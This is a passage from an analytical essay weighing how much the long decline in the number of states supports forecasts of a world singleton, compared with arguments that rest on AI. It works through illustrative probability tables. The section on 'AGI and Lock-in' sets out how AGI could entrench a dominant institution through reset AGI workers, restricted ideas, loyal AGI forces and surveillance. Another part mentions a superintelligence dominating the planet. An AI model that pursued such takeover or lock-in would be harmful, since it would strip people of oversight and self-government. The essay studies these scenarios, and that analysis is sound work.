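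Without AI, the trend gives little reason to expect a single power. Tegmark thinks present technology would probably be enough to keep a united world stable, as a federation of nations with police but no armies. But he thinks the present division is stable too. Similarly, driving on the left and driving on the right are both stable when everyone does the same, and people don't switch just because the other rule would work equally well. A long record of growing coordination doesn't show how the world would get from one stable arrangement to the other.

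Tegmark doesn't forecast a singleton, so citing him as predicting one from the trend overstates his position. He says that well-respected researchers take each of the possible outcomes seriously and that we don't yet know which one to expect.

### How a singleton could last

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, is about whether an institution that already dominated the world could stay in power. It argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

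Such an institution would first have to preserve its goal. A written constitution can't settle every new case, but the founders could store a digital mind that understood what they meant and consult it when new cases arose. They could keep many copies and correct any damage by majority vote. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of an error at a given point, the chance that the majority is wrong there is about 0.03 percent with three copies and 0.001 percent with five. Keeping copies on different continents would also protect against earthquakes and fires.

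The institution would then have to keep its AGI workers pursuing the goal, since their values might change as they learned about the world. It could reset them regularly, as in Shulman's superorganisms, or start fresh copies of the original mind to judge important decisions. If certain ideas kept changing the workers' values, it could stop them from encountering those ideas, even if this ended progress in philosophy.

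Finally, a dominant institution would have to prevent others from overthrowing it. It could make loyal AGIs that far outnumbered people or disloyal AIs. It might need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution or leaving for unsettled parts of space. The main remaining dangers would be alien civilizations and, in the very distant future, running out of usable resources.

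All of this depends on solving the control problem, which nobody has done yet. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution could solve it more easily than a company in a race, because it could ban competing AIs and take as long as it needed.

*AGI and Lock-in* discusses history mostly as an objection, since no past government has lasted anything like a million years. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted only twelve years. The paper replies that governments have fallen because of foreign intervention, the deaths of leaders, new technologies that favored new values, and rebellion, and argues that each of these causes could disappear. For example, there could be no invasion if there were no foreign states.

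*AGI and Lock-in* comes closest to the trend argument when it says that the world is more interconnected than ever and that a world government is a real possibility. Nearly all of the paper's argument depends on AGI. Its main claim does not depend on the observation about interconnection and world government, because it requires only that a world government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted one.

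The paper therefore supports Bostrom's suggestion that a singleton might be permanent, but it doesn't show that one is likely to form. It mostly leaves the likelihood of lock-in to other work, such as chapter 4 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by the philosopher William MacAskill. It does suggest that rival nations could unite by jointly designing AI systems to enforce a compromise between their goals. These systems would be much like Bostrom's treaty-enforcing agency.

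### Forecasts that need the trend

Some forecasters start from the falling number of independent political units. They argue that better communication, production and security caused the fall, and that AI will improve all three very quickly. They therefore expect countries to join or submit to a few large blocs within decades, and a single authority to eventually replace the blocs.

The trend is a premise of the forecast. Without it, the forecast would rest on the claim that AI will favor large powers over small ones, but there are reasons to expect the opposite, such as governments' reluctance to give up power and the spread of AI models that anyone can download. The forecasters use the long decline in the number of independent political units to argue that the forces for unification are stronger. Without AI, the decline might still continue, but there would be no reason to expect it to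 reach a single unit within decades.

At the other extreme, Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a singleton in which a single artificial superintelligence dominates the planet. It could result from the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which improvements in AI set off an intelligence explosion. This singleton couldn't arise without AI, and a trend in the size of states wouldn't affect whether it arose.

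The table below gives the result of both removals for six of the arguments.

| Argument | What remains without the trend | What remains without AI | Role of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's note | New technologies and the need for coordination | The trend, nanotechnology and treaties | Support |
| *Superintelligence* | All the mechanisms | Very little | Weak support in chapter 11, absent from the argument for a decisive lead |
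| Tegmark | A takeover after a fast takeoff | Wider coordination, but no clear path to a single power | Support for wider coordination only |
| *AGI and Lock-in* | The main claim | Very little | Support for a side remark |
| Forethought's note on world government | The whole argument | Nothing | Absent from the argument |
| The falling number of states | A claim that AI favors large powers | A slow decline with no date | Premise |

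In general, the more precisely a writer explains how AI would produce a singleton, the less the argument depends on the trend. Bostrom, for example, put the trend first among his reasons in a short note but barely used it in a long book on AI.

### What the trend adds in numbers

The trend's effect on a forecast can be estimated by treating worlds with and without a decisive AI lead separately. Let D mean that someone gets such a lead and S that a singleton forms. Then

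P(S) = P(D) × P(S given D) + (1 − P(D)) × P(S given no D).

All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose the chance of a decisive lead is 0.3, the chance of a singleton given that lead is 0.8, and the chance of one without it is 0.2. The total is then

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38.

Now suppose we conclude from the trend that states are fairly likely to unite even if nobody gets a decisive lead, and we raise P(S given no D) from 0.2 to 0.4. The total rises to 0.52. If the chance of a decisive lead is 0.7, the same evidence raises the total by much less.

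| Chance of a decisive lead | P(S) without the trend | P(S) with the trend | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The trend matters more when a decisive lead is less likely, because it affects only the scenarios where nobody gets one. People who are skeptical of an intelligence explosion therefore have the most reason to care about the history of states. Naudé, for example, thinks the Singularity is still science fiction and that AI systems built for narrow, well-defined situations pose little threat of a sudden takeoff. Someone who agreed with him but still expected a singleton would have to base that forecast mostly on history, treaties or cheaper government.

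RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes a dispute over whether an early economic advantage in AGI would erode or become permanent. The chance of a decisive lead depends partly on the answer. Someone who comes to expect a permanent advantage should give the trend less weight, even if they have learned nothing new about history.

The trend can also decide whether a singleton seems more likely than not. With these numbers, the total exceeds one half without the trend only if the chance of a decisive lead is more than 50 percent, but with the trend, 25 percent is enough. For a forecaster who puts that chance at 30 percent, the trend only adds to the probability of a singleton, but the claim that a singleton is "more likely true than not" depends on it, while a forecaster who puts the chance at 70 percent can make that claim without the trend.

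The trend's effect on the forecast also depends on which reason we remove first. If we start at 0.52 and remove the trend, the forecast falls by 14 percentage points, to 0.38. If we first rule out a decisive lead, the forecast falls to 0.40, and removing the trend then lowers it by another 20 points, to 0.20. Neither figure is the trend's true share, because each reason partly makes up for the loss of the other.

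The calculation assumes that the trend has no effect on what the holder of a decisive lead would do, which may be wrong. If rulers in the past usually absorbed neighbors who couldn't resist, we might expect a future leader to do the same. If this evidence raised P(S given D) from 0.7 to 0.8, and the chance of a decisive lead were 70 percent, the forecast would rise by 7 points, slightly more than the 6 points in the table. A recent counterexample is the United States, which did not try to absorb other countries when it alone had nuclear weapons.

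### Counting the same evidence twice

The greatest risk in combining the two kinds of argument is double counting. A forecaster might argue that political units will keep growing because AI will make them easier to control, and then give easier control as a separate reason to expect a singleton. Tegmark avoids this mistake by presenting better communication as the explanation of the trend, not as additional evidence. A forecaster relying on Bostrom's note could make it more easily, because the note lists the trend and the technologies that might help a singleton form as separate considerations.

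The error can be large. In the example, the chance of a singleton without a decisive lead was 0.2 before considering the trend, or odds of 1 to 4. The trend raised it to 0.4, or odds of 2 to 3. Suppose the forecaster then treats the lower cost of control as independent evidence that doubles the odds to 4 to 3. The chance rises to 0.57, and with a 30 percent chance of a decisive lead, the overall forecast rises from 0.52 to 0.64. If she had already assumed this lower cost when she decided that the trend would continue, the extra 12 percentage points come from counting it twice.

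To avoid it, she can start with how much easier AI makes control and then ask what the history adds. Suppose easier control alone would raise the chance from 0.2 to 0.35, and the history then raises it to 0.4. The trend now adds 3.5 percentage points to the overall forecast instead of 14.

A forecaster can still learn from history, though not from theory, how much political units grew when control became easier. The evidence is mixed, because over the last two thousand years the largest states have grown in area but not in their share of the world's people. If she had expected easier communication to unite the world, she might lower her forecast.

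A second way to count the evidence twice is to treat world conquest by one AI project as a continuation of the trend. Such a conquest would make political units larger, but the first term of the formula already includes it. The trend should raise the second term only if it gives a reason to expect unification when nobody has a decisive lead.

Using the same fact in both terms isn't always a mistake, though. Easier control could help a conqueror hold the world or help equal powers run a common government. These are separate scenarios, so a forecaster can allow for both.

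### Near dates and distant ones

The trend's share of a forecast also depends on the date, because political units have grown so slowly. The rule of succession used earlier put the chance of a world state in the next century at 1 in 52, after fifty centuries without one. For the next k centuries, the same rule gives

k / (51 + k).

That is about 0.4 percent for the next twenty years, 16 percent for the next thousand years and 50 percent for the next five thousand. Suppose we attribute these probabilities entirely to the trend, which is generous, and treat them as the chances of a singleton if nobody gets a decisive lead. Suppose also that the chance of a decisive lead is 10 percent within twenty years and 30 percent over the longer periods, and that such a lead produces a singleton 80 percent of the time.

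| Period | From a decisive lead | From the trend | Trend's share of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 8% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 1,000 years | 24% | 11% | 32% |
| 5,000 years | 24% | 35% | 59% |

Removing the trend would hardly change the forecast for the next twenty years. A forecaster who expects a singleton by the 2040s needs reasons to think that AI will produce one, and the growth of states since ancient Egypt adds almost nothing to those reasons. In a forecast for the next five thousand years, the trend contributes more than the AI lead does.

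The longer forecasts depend most on the trend, and they are also less reliable, because they assume that the conditions behind the last fifty centuries will hold for the next fifty. If AI changes who lives in states and how governments control them, that assumption could fail within the next century.
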